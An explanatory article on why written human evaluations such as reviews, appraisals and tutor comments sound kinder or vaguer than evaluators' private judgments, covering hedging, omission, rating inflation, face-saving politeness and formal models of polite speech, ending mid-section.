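# Politeness, hedging and grade inflation in written human evaluations

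## What does it mean for written tone and judgment to come apart?

A written evaluation is a text, often with a score, in which one person assesses another's work or conduct. Referees write them about manuscripts, students about courses, supervisors about staff and buyers about sellers. Evaluators often write something kinder or vaguer than their actual judgment, so readers who must act on the text, such as an editor or the next buyer, have to work out what the evaluator really thought.

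Suppose a client pays a freelancer for a ten-page market report. It arrives on time and the figures are right, but the argument is unfocused and the second half needs rewriting. The client tells a colleague, "It'll do, but I wouldn't use them again," but writes on the hiring platform, "Thanks for the quick turnaround! Solid work, though the second half could perhaps be a little clearer," and gives five stars out of five. When a similar job comes up a month later, the client hires somebody else.

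The private judgment is what the client thinks of the report, whether or not the client states it. Tone is how favourable the written comment sounds, which researchers usually measure with a sentiment score, a number that a program assigns to the wording. The five stars are a numerical score, in this case more favourable than the comment, and hiring somebody else is behaviour. Even the remark to the colleague is only evidence of the private judgment, since the client may have wanted to seem hard to please.

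Tone and judgment decouple when the link between them becomes too weak for a reader to infer one from the other. Kind wording alone does not cause this. If a client always called mediocre reports "solid work" and good ones "superb", a reader who knew the habit could still tell which reports the client thought were good.

People word criticism kindly partly to protect face, the public self-image that they try to maintain for themselves and others. "The second half is a muddle" threatens the freelancer's face, and perhaps the client's too, because the client may look harsh. "Perhaps", "a little" and "could be clearer" are hedges, words or phrases that weaken a claim. Formal models of polite speech treat choosing such words as a trade-off between informing listeners and sparing their feelings. In *Interpretations of messages* (2005), 354 participants read about a classmate commenting on a poor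 public speech. They judged vague comments more polite than plain criticism, but less honest and less competent.

The gap between tone and judgment also matters for reward inference, which means estimating a person's reward function from what they do, choose or say. A reward function is a numerical description of how good outcomes are, which a learning system then tries to maximise. If the reward function is inferred from written comments, and their tone is treated as an accurate measure of the client's judgment, it will overestimate how much the client valued the market report.

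### Softening, omission, overstatement and silence

An evaluator can sound more positive than their judgment in several ways, some harder for the reader to detect than others. Softening keeps the criticism but weakens the words, as when "muddled" becomes "could perhaps be a little clearer". A reader who knows the convention can still infer the stronger criticism. Omission leaves the criticism out, as when the client thanks the freelancer for the quick turnaround and never mentions the second half. Every sentence is true, and only a reader who knows what a full review normally covers can notice that something is missing.

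Overstatement is even harder to detect, because it looks the same as sincere praise. To show that written praise can inflate too, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020), a study of a large online labour market, quotes an employer who wrote, "This is the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development!" But the employer may have been sincerely delighted.

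People use some of these forms of deception more readily than others. In *Deceptive Communication*, Alempaki, Burdea and Read (2021) ran a game in which a sender learned that the true colour was blue but earned more if a receiver guessed red. Each sender chose between the truth and one deceptive alternative, which was a direct lie, a false claim not to know, a partial truth or silence. When the receiver would never find out what the sender had done, senders who could tell a direct lie deceived less often than those who could tell a partial truth or stay silent, even though senders, if anything, expected the lie to work better. When the receiver would find out, the difference between lying and silence was no longer significant, but partial truth was still more common than lying. Alempaki and colleagues attribute this pattern to lying being psychologically harder, since a partial truth misleads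 without requiring the sender to state a falsehood. Receivers mostly took messages at face value.

These senders deceived for money at the receiver's expense, unlike a client being nice to a freelancer, and they had no option to send a softened message. If the pattern still carries over, polite evaluations should omit things more often than they overstate outright. That would be a problem for sentiment scores, which measure only the written words.

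Some softening is unintentional. In six studies with 1,883 participants, Schaerer, Kern and colleagues (2018, *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals*) found that managers overestimate how accurately employees perceive their negative feedback, so a manager can think they have delivered bad news that the employee has missed.

Some evaluators write nothing, which leaves no text to interpret. Digitopoly's *Fixing the Reputation Score at ebay* (2014) relays an example from the economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, who compared two eBay sellers. Each had 99 positive reviews and one negative, so eBay's formula gave both a score of 99%. But one had made 120 sales and the other 150, so 20 of the first seller's buyers and 50 of the second's had left no review. As a share of all sales, the positive reviews come to 82.5% and 66%.

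Whether those lower figures are closer to the truth depends on why the buyers left no review. Chicago Booth's *Making bid for more accurate eBay seller profiles* points out that leaving a negative review takes more effort than leaving none, and that at least one seller sued a buyer over one. Satisfied buyers may also not bother to leave a review. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood call the general problem reporting bias, meaning that traders report some kinds of outcome more readily than others, so the public record differs from what they experienced.

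### Shift, compression and pooling

How much of an evaluator's judgment a reader can recover depends less on how kind the evaluator is than on how that kindness changes the differences between the written evaluations. For example, an evaluator might privately mark three pieces of work at 3, 5 and 8 out of 10.

| What the evaluator does | Scores given | What a reader can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shift: adds 2 to everything | 5, 7, 10 | The order and the gaps at once; the judgments too, if the reader knows the size of the shift |
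| Compression: keeps a fifth of each distance from 5 | 4.6, 5, 5.6 | Everything in principle, but small slips can hide the differences |
| Pooling: gives everyone the same score | 9, 9, 9 | Nothing about which work was better |

On a real scale, one of these can turn into another. If an evaluator adds 2 to every score on a scale that stops at 10, work worth 9 gets a 10, the same as work worth 8, so the shift becomes pooling at the top. Rounded to whole numbers, the compressed scores become 5, 5 and 6, so the weakest and middling pieces also get the same score. A shift is easy to undo only when it is uniform. If one referee adds 2 and another adds nothing, a reader has to know which referee wrote which report to correct the scores.

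Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, work through a case with both a shift and a compression in it. Their manager sees a noisy signal of an employee's competence and wants to rate accurately, but minds underrating people more than overrating them. The best rating for such a manager is

rating = m + k × (signal − m) + c

where m is the average competence of all employees and k is the share of the variation in signals that reflects real differences in competence. The constant c is positive, and it grows with the manager's uncertainty and with the dislike of underrating.

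In their example, m is 50, k is 0.64, and the manager considers underrating six times worse than overrating, which makes c about 5.1. One employee's signal is 60 and another's is 40. The manager knows that these signals partly reflect luck, so he or she estimates the employees' competence at 56.4 and 43.6, then adds 5.1 to each and writes down 61.5 and 48.7. The 20-point gap between the signals becomes a gap of less than 13 points between the written ratings.

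All of that shrinkage happened before the manager wrote anything. The estimates of 56.4 and 43.6 are the manager's private judgments, and they are close because the manager is unsure. Only the 5.1 is leniency, and a reader who knew that figure could subtract it to recover the private judgments exactly. Recovering the original signals would also require dividing by 0.64, which turns a one-point error in a rating into an error of about 1.6 points. A narrow spread of ratings is weak evidence of tact, since uncertainty also produces it.

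Pooling is visible in the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied. For a time, the platform asked employers a confidential question in addition to their public star rating: "Would you hire this freelancer again, if you had a similar project?" Of those who answered "definitely yes", 95.7% gave a public rating above 4.75 stars, as did 71.3% of those who answered "probably yes", 34.3% of those who answered "probably not" and 15.7% of those who answered "definitely not".

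When each group is weighted by its size, about 78% of top ratings came from employers who would definitely hire again and 17% from those who probably would. Just under 5% came from employers who probably or definitely would not, compared with about 15% among everyone who answered. A top rating is therefore a good sign, but a future employer can't tell from it whether the client was enthusiastic, mildly approving or, occasionally, dissatisfied.

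Partial pooling does less harm when there are many evaluations. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, built a model of eBay that allows for biased reporting and set its parameters using a survey and the site's records. They found that after 25 transactions the chance of correctly identifying a seller's type is above 95%. More evaluations help because the feedback bad sellers get still differs somewhat from the feedback good sellers get, and the difference accumulates. They would not help if every seller got identical feedback, and they reveal little about what any one buyer thought.

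### Leniency and inflation

Leniency is a rater's tendency to give higher evaluations than the performance warrants. Padgett (1988), in *Performance Appraisal in Context*, separates an employee's actual performance, the manager's private evaluation of it and the public evaluation that goes on file. Leniency can arise in either evaluation. A manager who thinks too well of an employee and writes exactly that is lenient but candid. Written tone differs from judgment only when the public evaluation differs from the private one. Comparing ratings with an objective record of performance does not show whether the leniency arose in the manager's private judgment or in the writing.

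Inflation is a rise over time in the grade or wording that people give to the same quality of work. In Filippas and colleagues' definition, an employer who gets satisfaction u from a job gives a score of S(u), plus some random variation. If an employer with the same satisfaction later gives S(u) + τ, then τ is the inflation. Average scores can also rise without inflation if u rises because the work has got better or workers are better matched to jobs. One of their checks compares the scores of jobs that employers described with the same word. Employers who called a job "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

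Scores from different years remain comparable if leniency is steady, but not if there is inflation, because somebody who earned a 4.2 under the old standard then looks worse than a newcomer with a 4.5 who may be no better. The literature uses these terms loosely. The "inflation" in Golman and Bhatia's title is leniency, since nothing in their model of ratings changes over time.

### Stand-ins for private judgment

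Nobody can observe an evaluator's private judgment directly. The evaluator can report it, but that report is also addressed to an audience, and the evaluator may not have a settled number in mind. Researchers therefore look for a proxy that politeness should distort less than it distorts the public text.

The most common measure of private judgment is a confidential rating. Padgett asked managers at a large university in the American Midwest to re-rate one employee, for research purposes only, on the same form they had already completed for the employer. Of the 115 managers in the final sample, more than 70% had given the employer a higher rating on at least one item, which seems to show widespread distortion.

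But in 35% of all the differences, the public rating was lower than the private one. The forms had seven or nine items, and most managers filled them in again between three weeks and six and a half months later, so some ratings would have changed by chance. If chance were the only cause, roughly half the changes would go each way. The 65 to 35 split suggests that managers did tend to give higher ratings in public, but with a lot of noise, and the 70% figure alone overstates this tendency. The instructions may have added to it by mentioning that managers sometimes consider things other than performance.

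The labour-market data have a different weakness, which is that employers answered different questions in public and in private. Of those who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, while good private answers almost never accompanied bad public ratings. Noise can't easily explain that asymmetry, but an employer might think the work deserved four stars and still not want to hire the worker again at that price. The confidential answers also over-represent satisfied employers, since those who gave them had given higher public ratings than average.

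Decisions partly avoid the problem of audience, because a client who rehires a freelancer has money at stake. But decisions also depend on much besides judgment. At Padgett's university, a union contract fixed most pay rises and managers hardly ever dismissed anyone, so a researcher would have learned almost nothing about managers' opinions from pay and dismissals.

Repeat purchases are also an unreliable sign of satisfaction. A guest may never return to a rented flat because they have no reason to visit that city again, and in the marketplaces that Filippas and colleagues examined, the same provider was often unlikely to be free when a customer came back. Conversely, a buyer may stay with a mediocre supplier because they have no better option.

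Filippas and colleagues also used written comments as a stand-in. They trained a program on early reviews to predict the stars from the text, then applied it to later reviews. This is a reasonable way to test whether the stars have inflated, but it cannot establish whether the comments are candid, which requires evidence from outside the text.

How closely a stand-in must match a client's opinion depends on the question. It must track the opinion closely if it is used to measure how far that client's comment departs from what the client thinks. A stand-in can still detect inflation in public scores as long as it inflates more slowly than they do, though any inflation in the stand-in makes the estimate too low.

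## Why do people write more kindly than they judge?

Evaluators are sometimes kind for practical reasons, such as fear of getting a harsh rating in return, but they are also kind to strangers they will never meet. Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, recruited people online to write short essays, and others to comment on the essays and grade them from 1 to 5. Evaluators wrote more positively when they knew the writer would read their comments than when the comments were confidential. On average, comments meant for the writer of an essay graded 2 were as positive as confidential comments on an essay graded 3.

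### Criticism as a threat to face

The best-known explanation comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In *Universals in language usage* (1978), they studied three unrelated languages in detail and found remarkable parallels in how speakers word polite remarks. They reissued the work as a book, *Politeness*, in 1987.

One explanation for politeness is face, which has two sides. Positive face is the wish for others to approve of one's desires, values and opinions, and negative face is the wish to act freely and not be imposed upon. The business school HEC Paris explains in *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) that criticism threatens positive face because it can make the listener feel unappreciated or rejected, while requests threaten negative face. A client who tells a freelancer that half a report needs rewriting threatens both.

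Someone with a face-threatening thing to say has five options:

| Option | What the client might write |
|---|---|
| Say it baldly | "The second half is a muddle." |
| Positive politeness: show approval of the listener | "Your figures are excellent, so let's get the second half up to the same standard." |
| Negative politeness: avoid imposing | "I know you're busy, but could the second half perhaps be a little clearer?" |
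| Go off the record: hint | "I had to read the second half twice." |
| Leave it out | "Thanks for the quick turnaround!" |

A client who hints at a criticism can plausibly deny having made it, according to a course page from Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Whether a speaker hints depends on how much power the listener has over them, how well the two know each other, and how threatening their culture considers the remark.

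This explains why people soften criticism, but not when somebody should hint that a poem was bad, call it great, or just tell the truth.

### A model of polite feedback

In *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020) built a mathematical model to answer this question. In their running example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann's private judgment is a state s, from 0 to 3 hearts, and she chooses an utterance w. Speakers and listeners in the model reason about each other, and each level of reasoning builds on a simpler one.

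The simplest listener is a literal listener, who takes words at face value. This listener starts out thinking all four ratings are equally likely, then updates on the literal meaning of what Ann says. L0(s | w) is the probability the literal listener gives to state s after hearing w.

The first speaker talks to this literal listener and wants both to inform him and to make him feel good. The utility of an utterance is

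U1 = φ × ln L0(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E[V(s)] − C(w)

The first term is informational utility. It is zero if the listener ends up certain of the truth, and becomes more negative as the listener assigns the truth less probability. The second is social utility, where V(s) is how much the listener values a state, which Yoon and colleagues set equal to the number of hearts. E[V(s)] is therefore the average number of hearts the listener comes to believe he deserves. C(w) penalizes longer utterances, and φ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on being informative.

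People don't always pick the best option, so the model uses a softmax rule:

probability of saying w ∝ exp(α × U1)

When α is large, the speaker nearly always chooses the utterance with the highest utility. When α is zero, the choice is random.

Suppose Ann thinks the poem deserves 0 hearts and can choose from only three remarks. The beliefs in this table are invented, and the utilities ignore the effort of making each remark.

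| Utterance | Literal listener's beliefs in 0, 1, 2, 3 hearts | Informational utility | Social utility | U1 if φ = .6 | U1 if φ = .45 | U1 if φ = .3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | .9, .1, 0, 0 | −0.11 | 0.1 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| "not amazing" | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | −1.10 | 1.0 | −0.26 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| "good" | .05, .05, .45, .45 | −3.00 | 2.3 | −0.88 | −0.08 | 0.71 |

With Ann's opinion of the poem unchanged, moving from "terrible" to "not amazing" loses 0.99 of informational utility and gains 0.9 of social utility, so it becomes worthwhile once φ falls below about .48. Moving from "not amazing" to "good" loses another 1.90 and gains another 1.3, so it becomes worthwhile below about .41.

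The vague answer scores highest only in a narrow range, but the softmax rule lets Ann sometimes choose it outside that range and sometimes choose another answer within it. With φ at .45 and α at 10, she would say "not amazing" 54% of the time, "terrible" 33% and "good" 13%. So an evaluator will word the same judgment differently on different days, even if her opinion and motives stay the same.

If φ is zero, the speaker only wants to please, and the formula no longer depends on the true state. The speaker then says "good" about every poem, which is called pooling.

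### Why praise is harder to interpret than criticism

Bob knows that people can be nice, so he may wonder whether Ann meant what she said. The model's next level is a pragmatic listener, who works out the quality of the poem and the speaker's motives together:

L1(s, φ | w) ∝ probability that the first speaker says w given s and φ × P(s) × P(φ)

Suppose half the speakers care only about informing Bob, half care only about pleasing him, and all of them choose their best option from the table. The informative speakers say "terrible" for 0 hearts, "not amazing" for 1, and "good" for 2 or 3, while the kind speakers always say "good".

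Praise is harder to interpret than criticism because the speaker may only be being kind. If Bob hears "terrible", he can be sure that the poem deserved 0 hearts and that the speaker wasn't just being nice. If he hears "good", there is a two-in-three chance that the speaker was being nice, and a one-in-three chance that the poem deserved only 0 or 1 heart. A listener who took the word literally would put the chance of such a low score at one in ten.

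People seem to make some allowance for kindness when they read comments on their own work. In Benoît and colleagues' experiment, essay writers saw an evaluator's comments but not the grade. On average, they then moved their predictions towards the hidden grade, but not far enough. The receivers in Alempaki, Burdea and Read's game, by contrast, mostly took messages at face value. This may be because people have a lifetime of practice at reading polite comments, as Benoît and colleagues point out, but very little at reading messages about coloured balls or boxes in a laboratory.

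### Wanting to look both honest and kind

The last level is a second speaker, who knows that the listener is judging her as well as the poem. Her utility is

U2 = a × ln L1(s | w) + b × E[V(s)] + c × ln L1(φ | w) − C(w)

where a, b and c are the weights on her three goals and she chooses by the same softmax rule. The new third term is self-presentational utility. It is high when the listener concludes that she has the mix of motives, φ, that she wants him to see.

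This makes indirect wording attractive. If Ann calls Bob's poem "amazing", she seems kind but perhaps not honest, and if she calls it "terrible", she seems honest but not kind. Someone who only wanted to inform Bob would be more precise than "not terrible", and someone who only wanted to please him would give stronger praise, so he infers that Ann cares about both. She can't both be truthful about a 0-heart poem and make him happy, but she can show that she wanted to.

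To test the model, Yoon and colleagues asked 202 people in the United States to read 12 short scenarios like Bob and Ann's, one for each combination of four ratings and three goals (to be informative, to be kind, or to be both). Participants chose what Ann would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". The researchers did not mention self-presentation to them.

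When the work was bad and Ann wanted to be both informative and kind, participants used more negation, such as "It wasn't terrible", than when she had only one of those goals. The full model accounted for 97% of the variance in their choices, compared with 96% without the social goal, 92% without self-presentation, and 83% with only the informational goal.

Those percentages make the models look more alike than they are. Participants hardly ever chose some of the utterances, and predicting those near-zero rates raises a model's percentage a lot. Yoon and colleagues therefore relied on Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under each model and penalise needless flexibility. The data were at least 50,000 times more probable under the full model than under the next best. The full model was also the only one to reproduce people's strong preference for "not terrible" and "not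 bad" when Ann had both goals and the work deserved 0 hearts.

The fitted weights show that self-presentation mattered in every condition. When the instruction was only to be informative, its weight was .62 and the weight on kindness was .02. When the instruction was to be kind, they were .44 and .31. The two weights can't be compared directly, because one term is measured in log probabilities and the other in hearts, so these numbers don't show that people mostly care about appearances. Comparing the same weight across conditions is safer, and the weight on kindness rose, as expected, when the instruction was to be kind. Participants were also choosing words for an imaginary Ann, so the experiment shows how people expect a polite speaker to talk. They may be blunter or more evasive when the poet is a friend.

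### Keeping bad news back

Ann has to say something, but people with bad news can also keep it to themselves. Psychologists call the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes the original 1970 experiment. An experimenter announced that an absent participant should phone home, for either good or bad news, and then left. When that participant, really an actor, came in, 35 of the 36 people in the study mentioned the message. Among the people who knew what kind of news it was, 82% said so when it was good, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after the actor asked whether they knew anything else.

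In a 1972 follow-up, everybody passed good news on to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. Yet 85% told a bystander what kind of news had come. So people are reluctant to give bad news to the person it affects but don't mind talking about it with others.

Researchers disagree about whether people withhold bad news to protect themselves or the recipient. Several experiments on actual behaviour, including Jeffries and Hornsey's *Withholding negative feedback* (2012), concluded that messengers were mainly protecting themselves. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, reached a different conclusion after asking students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam result. Among the 309 students in the main analysis, reluctance to share the result averaged 5.4 out of 7 for a fail and 2.3 for a pass. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance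 strongly, fear of blame predicted it weakly, and fear of making a bad impression did not predict it.

But Dibble's analysis appears to combine the passes and the fails. A fail raises both reluctance and the fear of upsetting someone, so the two would be correlated even if the fear didn't cause the reluctance. People who want to look kind may also say they were thinking of their friend.

Better evidence that appearances aren't everything comes from an experiment with postcards, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979).<br>

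In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers deliberately lost postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. The finders had hardly any image to protect, since they were sending on a stranger's card. Even so, when the message was important, they returned more of the cards with good news than of those with bad news in every city except Madrid.

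People sometimes withhold feedback because they wrongly assume the other person doesn't want it. PsyPost's *Psychologists conducted several experiments on giving and receiving feedback* reports a pilot study in which a research assistant handed out surveys with an obvious smear of chocolate or lipstick on her face. Of the 155 people who noticed it, four told her. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*, about 40% of the reasons people later gave for not telling her were that she wouldn't want to know. The main experiments, published as *Constructive Feedback*, found that people consistently underestimate how much others want such feedback.

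People are also more forthcoming when the information is useful. *A quarter of managers withhold feedback*, from the University of Portsmouth, describes an experiment in which managers more often held back negative feedback when it was imprecise or came too late to affect the worker's decision. But about one in four withheld feedback even when it was positive, so managers don't always stay silent out of tact.

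A duty to speak also seems to affect how people deliver bad news. Head and colleagues told 35 students playing middle managers to pass on budget decisions. The students delivered bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone, although the researchers had expected them to use memos to avoid it. Referees and supervisors are more like these students than like the people in the 1970 experiment, because they have to deliver a verdict and can only choose how to word it.

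### Well-meant lies

A prosocial lie is a lie told to benefit another person. In *Lying Because We Care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) had 396 students rate a weak essay privately, then rate it again knowing that the writer would see the result. Before the second rating, all the students learned that honest feedback could help the writer improve the essay for a contest. The average rating still rose from 26.0 to 29.7 out of 100.

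Half of the students had also read a message from the writer about a cousin's death, and the other half had read one about a trip to buy groceries. Ratings rose by 5.4 points in the bereavement group and by 2.1 in the groceries group. Since everybody gave the private rating first, a second reading might explain some of the overall rise, but it can't easily explain the difference between two randomly assigned groups. The bereavement group cared more about preventing emotional harm, and the researchers found no sign that it cared less about honesty.

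People who tell kind lies can gain socially. In three studies, *Are liars ethical* (2014) found that people think better of someone's moral character when that person lies to help others. In *Selective (dis)honesty*, Cantarero and Białek (2025) asked 296 people about characters who commented on two badly cooked dishes. The character who praised both dishes scored 5.2 out of 7 for morality, against 4.8 for the one who told both cooks the truth. But the flatterer scored lower for trustworthiness, at 3.7 against 5.5. In a second study, 59% of participants wanted the honest character to judge their own cooking.

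The morality score averaged four items, including how empathetic and how peaceful the character seemed. The two characters didn't differ significantly on the single item asking how good the character was, so part of the flatterer's advantage is about warmth. The results still fit the idea of self-presentation well. Evaluators seem less trustworthy when they flatter and less warm when they are blunt, which gives them a reason to look for wording that avoids both.

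Kindness also depends on the recipient, so even a single evaluator does not inflate all feedback by the same amount. *I Like the Food You Made!* found that people are most likely to give overly positive feedback to someone who wants to excel and handles failure badly.

### Limited vocabulary, habit and culture

Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that real evaluators can choose from far more than eight responses. In *Polite Speech Generation in Humans and Language Models*, Zhao and Hawkins reused the scenarios with 156 people who could write whatever they liked. One participant, asked to be both informative and kind about a 0-heart poem, wrote, "You are talented. Put in more effort and it will be superb." This answer praises the poet and only implies that the poem fell short, without using any negation. The conflict between being informative and being kind also arises in free writing, but "wasn't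 terrible" may be prominent in the original results largely because participants had so few other tactful options.

The model also assumes that Bob has no idea how good his poem was. A freelancer usually has some idea of how good their work is, and hearing that the second half is superb won't do much to cheer up one who knows it is weak. The model's social utility also includes only how the listener feels now. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a version that accounted for the future could explain why telling the truth is often kind.

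The linguist Marina Terkourafi raises a more basic objection in *Reconfiguring the strategic/non-strategic binary in im/politeness research* (2023). She argues that people can't work out what listeners will think of them every time they speak, because it would take too much effort. Mostly they say what they usually say in that situation, and listeners find it polite because it is what they expected. The model assumes that longer phrases take more effort, but a stock phrase is easy to produce however long it is.

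Terkourafi's evidence comes partly from research on irony. At first, readers took longer to understand ironic remarks than literal ones, but when irony regularly followed a bad event, the more socially inclined readers learned to expect it and sped up. This is an analogy and doesn't show how people produce polite feedback. The model could also predict people's choices correctly without describing what goes on in their heads. Terkourafi applies it only to unusual remarks and proposes a continuum from full calculation to pure habit.

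Polite comments can be easier to interpret when writers make them out of habit, because a reader who knows the convention doesn't have to wonder about the writer's motives. A newcomer may still mistake a stock phrase for praise.

Conventions differ between cultures, which is a problem for any universal theory of politeness. Terkourafi recounts a long dispute over Japanese honorifics, the word forms that mark respect. The linguist Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that speakers choose them to acknowledge people's social positions, without calculating how to protect anyone's face. Other linguists replied that using honorifics correctly does protect face, because it shows the speaker is well brought up. Even closely related communities can disagree about what sounds polite. Speakers in Greek cities use diminutives and the polite plural more than Cypriots do, and Cypriots can find this hypocritical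 or stand-offish.

Yoon and colleagues reply that cultures may put different weights on the three goals, or value the same rating differently. In their model, a speaker who wants to look informative should be more negative than one who simply is informative. They suggest that a group in which everyone wants to seem rigorous could therefore become more critical than its members' opinions justify. The model allows these possibilities, but an experiment confined to the United States can't test them. Zhu, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, notes that researchers have done little work on how feedback differs across cultures.

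## Does a hedge signal doubt or tact?

Suppose the client had written "The sample may be a problem" in the comment on the market report. The client might not know enough about sampling to be sure, might be certain that the sample is useless but want to spare the freelancer's feelings, or might be fairly sure but afraid of looking foolish if the sample turns out to be fine. The freelancer can't tell which from the word "may" alone.

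Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012), in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers*, describe the same three functions. A hedge can report how likely the speaker thinks something is, protect the listener's face, or protect the speaker from blame for a wrong prediction. Tact normally makes a criticism weaker than the judgment behind it, but self-protection can make it weaker or stronger. A reviewer who fears missing a serious flaw more than raising a false alarm may write "very probably" while thinking "possibly".

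### Kinds of hedge

Different hedges weaken different parts of a criticism.

| Kind of hedge | Example | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "The sample may be too small." | How likely the flaw is |
| Stance adverb | "The sample is perhaps too small." | How sure the writer sounds |
| Vague quantity | "Some of the charts are hard to read." | How widespread the flaw is |
| Submodifier | "The argument is rather loose." | How serious the flaw is |
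| Attribution to oneself | "I found the second half hard to follow." | Whether other readers would agree |

Lee's doctoral thesis on tutors' comments, *A Genre Analysis of Written Academic Feedback* (2013), uses the first four groups. Lee treats "I think" as vague language, but it functions differently, by limiting the claim to one person's view.

A reader who suspects tact should therefore assume that the flaw is more likely than "may" suggests, or that it affects more charts than "some" suggests. *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005) gives the example of a visiting speaker who asks a student what people thought of the talk and hears, "Some thought you were terribly long," when the whole audience may have thought so.

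### How tutors hedge

In a companion article, *Hedging expressions used in academic written feedback* (2013), Lee counted modal verbs in 126 reports that 11 tutors at a British university wrote on English students' essays. The reports totalled 35,941 words and contained 441 modals used as hedges, or 3.5 per report. "Could" (158 uses), "would" (102) and "might" (70) made up three-quarters of them, while "must" appeared only six times. The tutors tended to use "must" and "should" for mechanical points about writing, and hedged more when they criticised an essay or suggested improvements. Some comments contained several hedges, such as "I think you could have developed this a little".

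One tutor wrote 384 of the 441 modal verbs, so the corpus is weak evidence about tutors in general. However, the other ten tutors used modals at almost the same rate, 12.6 per thousand words compared with 12.2 for that tutor.

Lee could not ask the tutors what they had really thought, because they were reluctant to give interviews. Sometimes the subject of the comment makes the motive for a hedge fairly clear. One tutor told a student that they had used a semicolon where they "may not have needed any kind of punctuation". An English tutor presumably knows whether a sentence needs punctuation, so this "may" is probably tact. Doubt is more plausible in "might be overstating some of your points", since the tutor may not know all the evidence. "Could have developed" points to something the student failed to do rather than expressing a probability.

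### How readers interpret "possibly"

Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, tested how people choose between the two readings. French adults imagined their family doctor telling them they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and then the same about deafness (or the other way round). The two conditions were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or to break the news tactfully. The table shows the average best-matching probability among 810 people.

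| Condition | Share who saw tact | Probability if they saw doubt | Probability if they saw tact | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% | 67% |

People who saw tact inferred a much higher probability, whichever condition the doctor mentioned. Almost all of the eight-point difference in the last column is because more people saw tact in the message about deafness. If only 17% had seen tact there, the overall figure for deafness would have been about 58%. The 295 people who saw doubt in both messages gave nearly the same probability for both conditions.

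But participants chose the motive after rating the probabilities, so someone who thought deafness likely for another reason could have decided afterwards that the doctor was being tactful. Self-protection was also not an option in the question about motive, and the researchers excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness.

Their 2005 experiment is closer to ordinary criticism. They gave 112 students at a British business school statements containing "possibly" or "probably". Some were neutral forecasts, such as a snowstorm in Scotland, and others were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have made a big mistake". The probability that best matched "possibly" was 58% in the neutral statements and 70% in the criticisms and impositions. For "probably", the figures were 67% and 80%.

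Tact may not explain the whole difference. Listeners had another reason to assume more confidence in a criticism, because a speaker can know that somebody has made a mistake but can't be sure about next week's snow. Bonnefon and Villejoubert had also predicted that both words would suggest near certainty in a criticism. The averages fell well short of that, so listeners did not treat the hedge as mere politeness.

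A reader may also understand a hedge literally but not believe it. *Believing What You're Told* makes this distinction in a critique of later experiments by Bonnefon and colleagues on polite uses of "some". A freelancer could understand that "some of the charts" means "not all of them" and still suspect that the client disliked every one.

### Whether writers hedge out of tact

Readers may mistake a writer's uncertainty for tact. In an experiment published in 2016 by the psychologists Holtgraves and Perdew, participants gave unwelcome opinions in their own words. In one scenario, a friend was failing at university, perhaps from drinking and partying too much. Participants addressed either the friend or a third party, and imagined being 20%, 50% or 80% sure of the opinion.

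Clelland and Haigh (2023) expected people to hedge more when addressing the friend, but *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* reports that participants used words like "possibly" and "might" too rarely for a reliable comparison. Instead, they were more indirect with the friend, making remarks such as "Well I'd be failing too if I partied that often". The more indirect the wording was, the less probable other people judged the claim to be when they read the messages. These readers seem to have taken indirectness as a sign of doubt, whereas many people took the doctor's "possibly" as a sign of tact.

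Clelland and Haigh expected a formal setting to bring out more polite hedging. They analysed 200 letters in which people who had never worked in health care played a medical specialist and announced a serious diagnosis. The specialist was either certain or uncertain, and wrote to either the patient or the patient's family doctor.

Uncertain specialists used 5.6 hedges per letter and certain ones 3.0. Letters written to the patient contained slightly more hedges than other letters, but the difference was not significant. They contained nearly three times as many phrases such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry" (1.24 per letter, compared with 0.43). The specialists therefore expressed doubt mainly through hedges and tact mainly through these phrases. But even the certain specialists hedged three times per letter, so a hedge did not prove that the writer doubted the diagnosis.

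Tact affects probability words more clearly when people have no other way to express it. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?* (2013), Juanchich and Sirota told participants to be informative, tactful or cautious, and those told to be tactful or cautious chose phrases that conveyed a lower risk. That might only show that people can follow instructions, so in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (2015), Sirota and Juanchich let 132 Americans choose a phrase before asking them why they chose it.

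Participants imagined believing that a friend's used car had a 50% chance of breaking down within months, and that a friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing value. For each, they picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable". About 42% of the reasons they gave were tact or caution in case they were wrong. These are the combined results for the car and the shares, leaving out a few people who gave other reasons:

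| Speaker's reason | Understated the risk | Chose "evenly probable" | Overstated the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| To convey the probability | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful | 39% | 29% | 32% |
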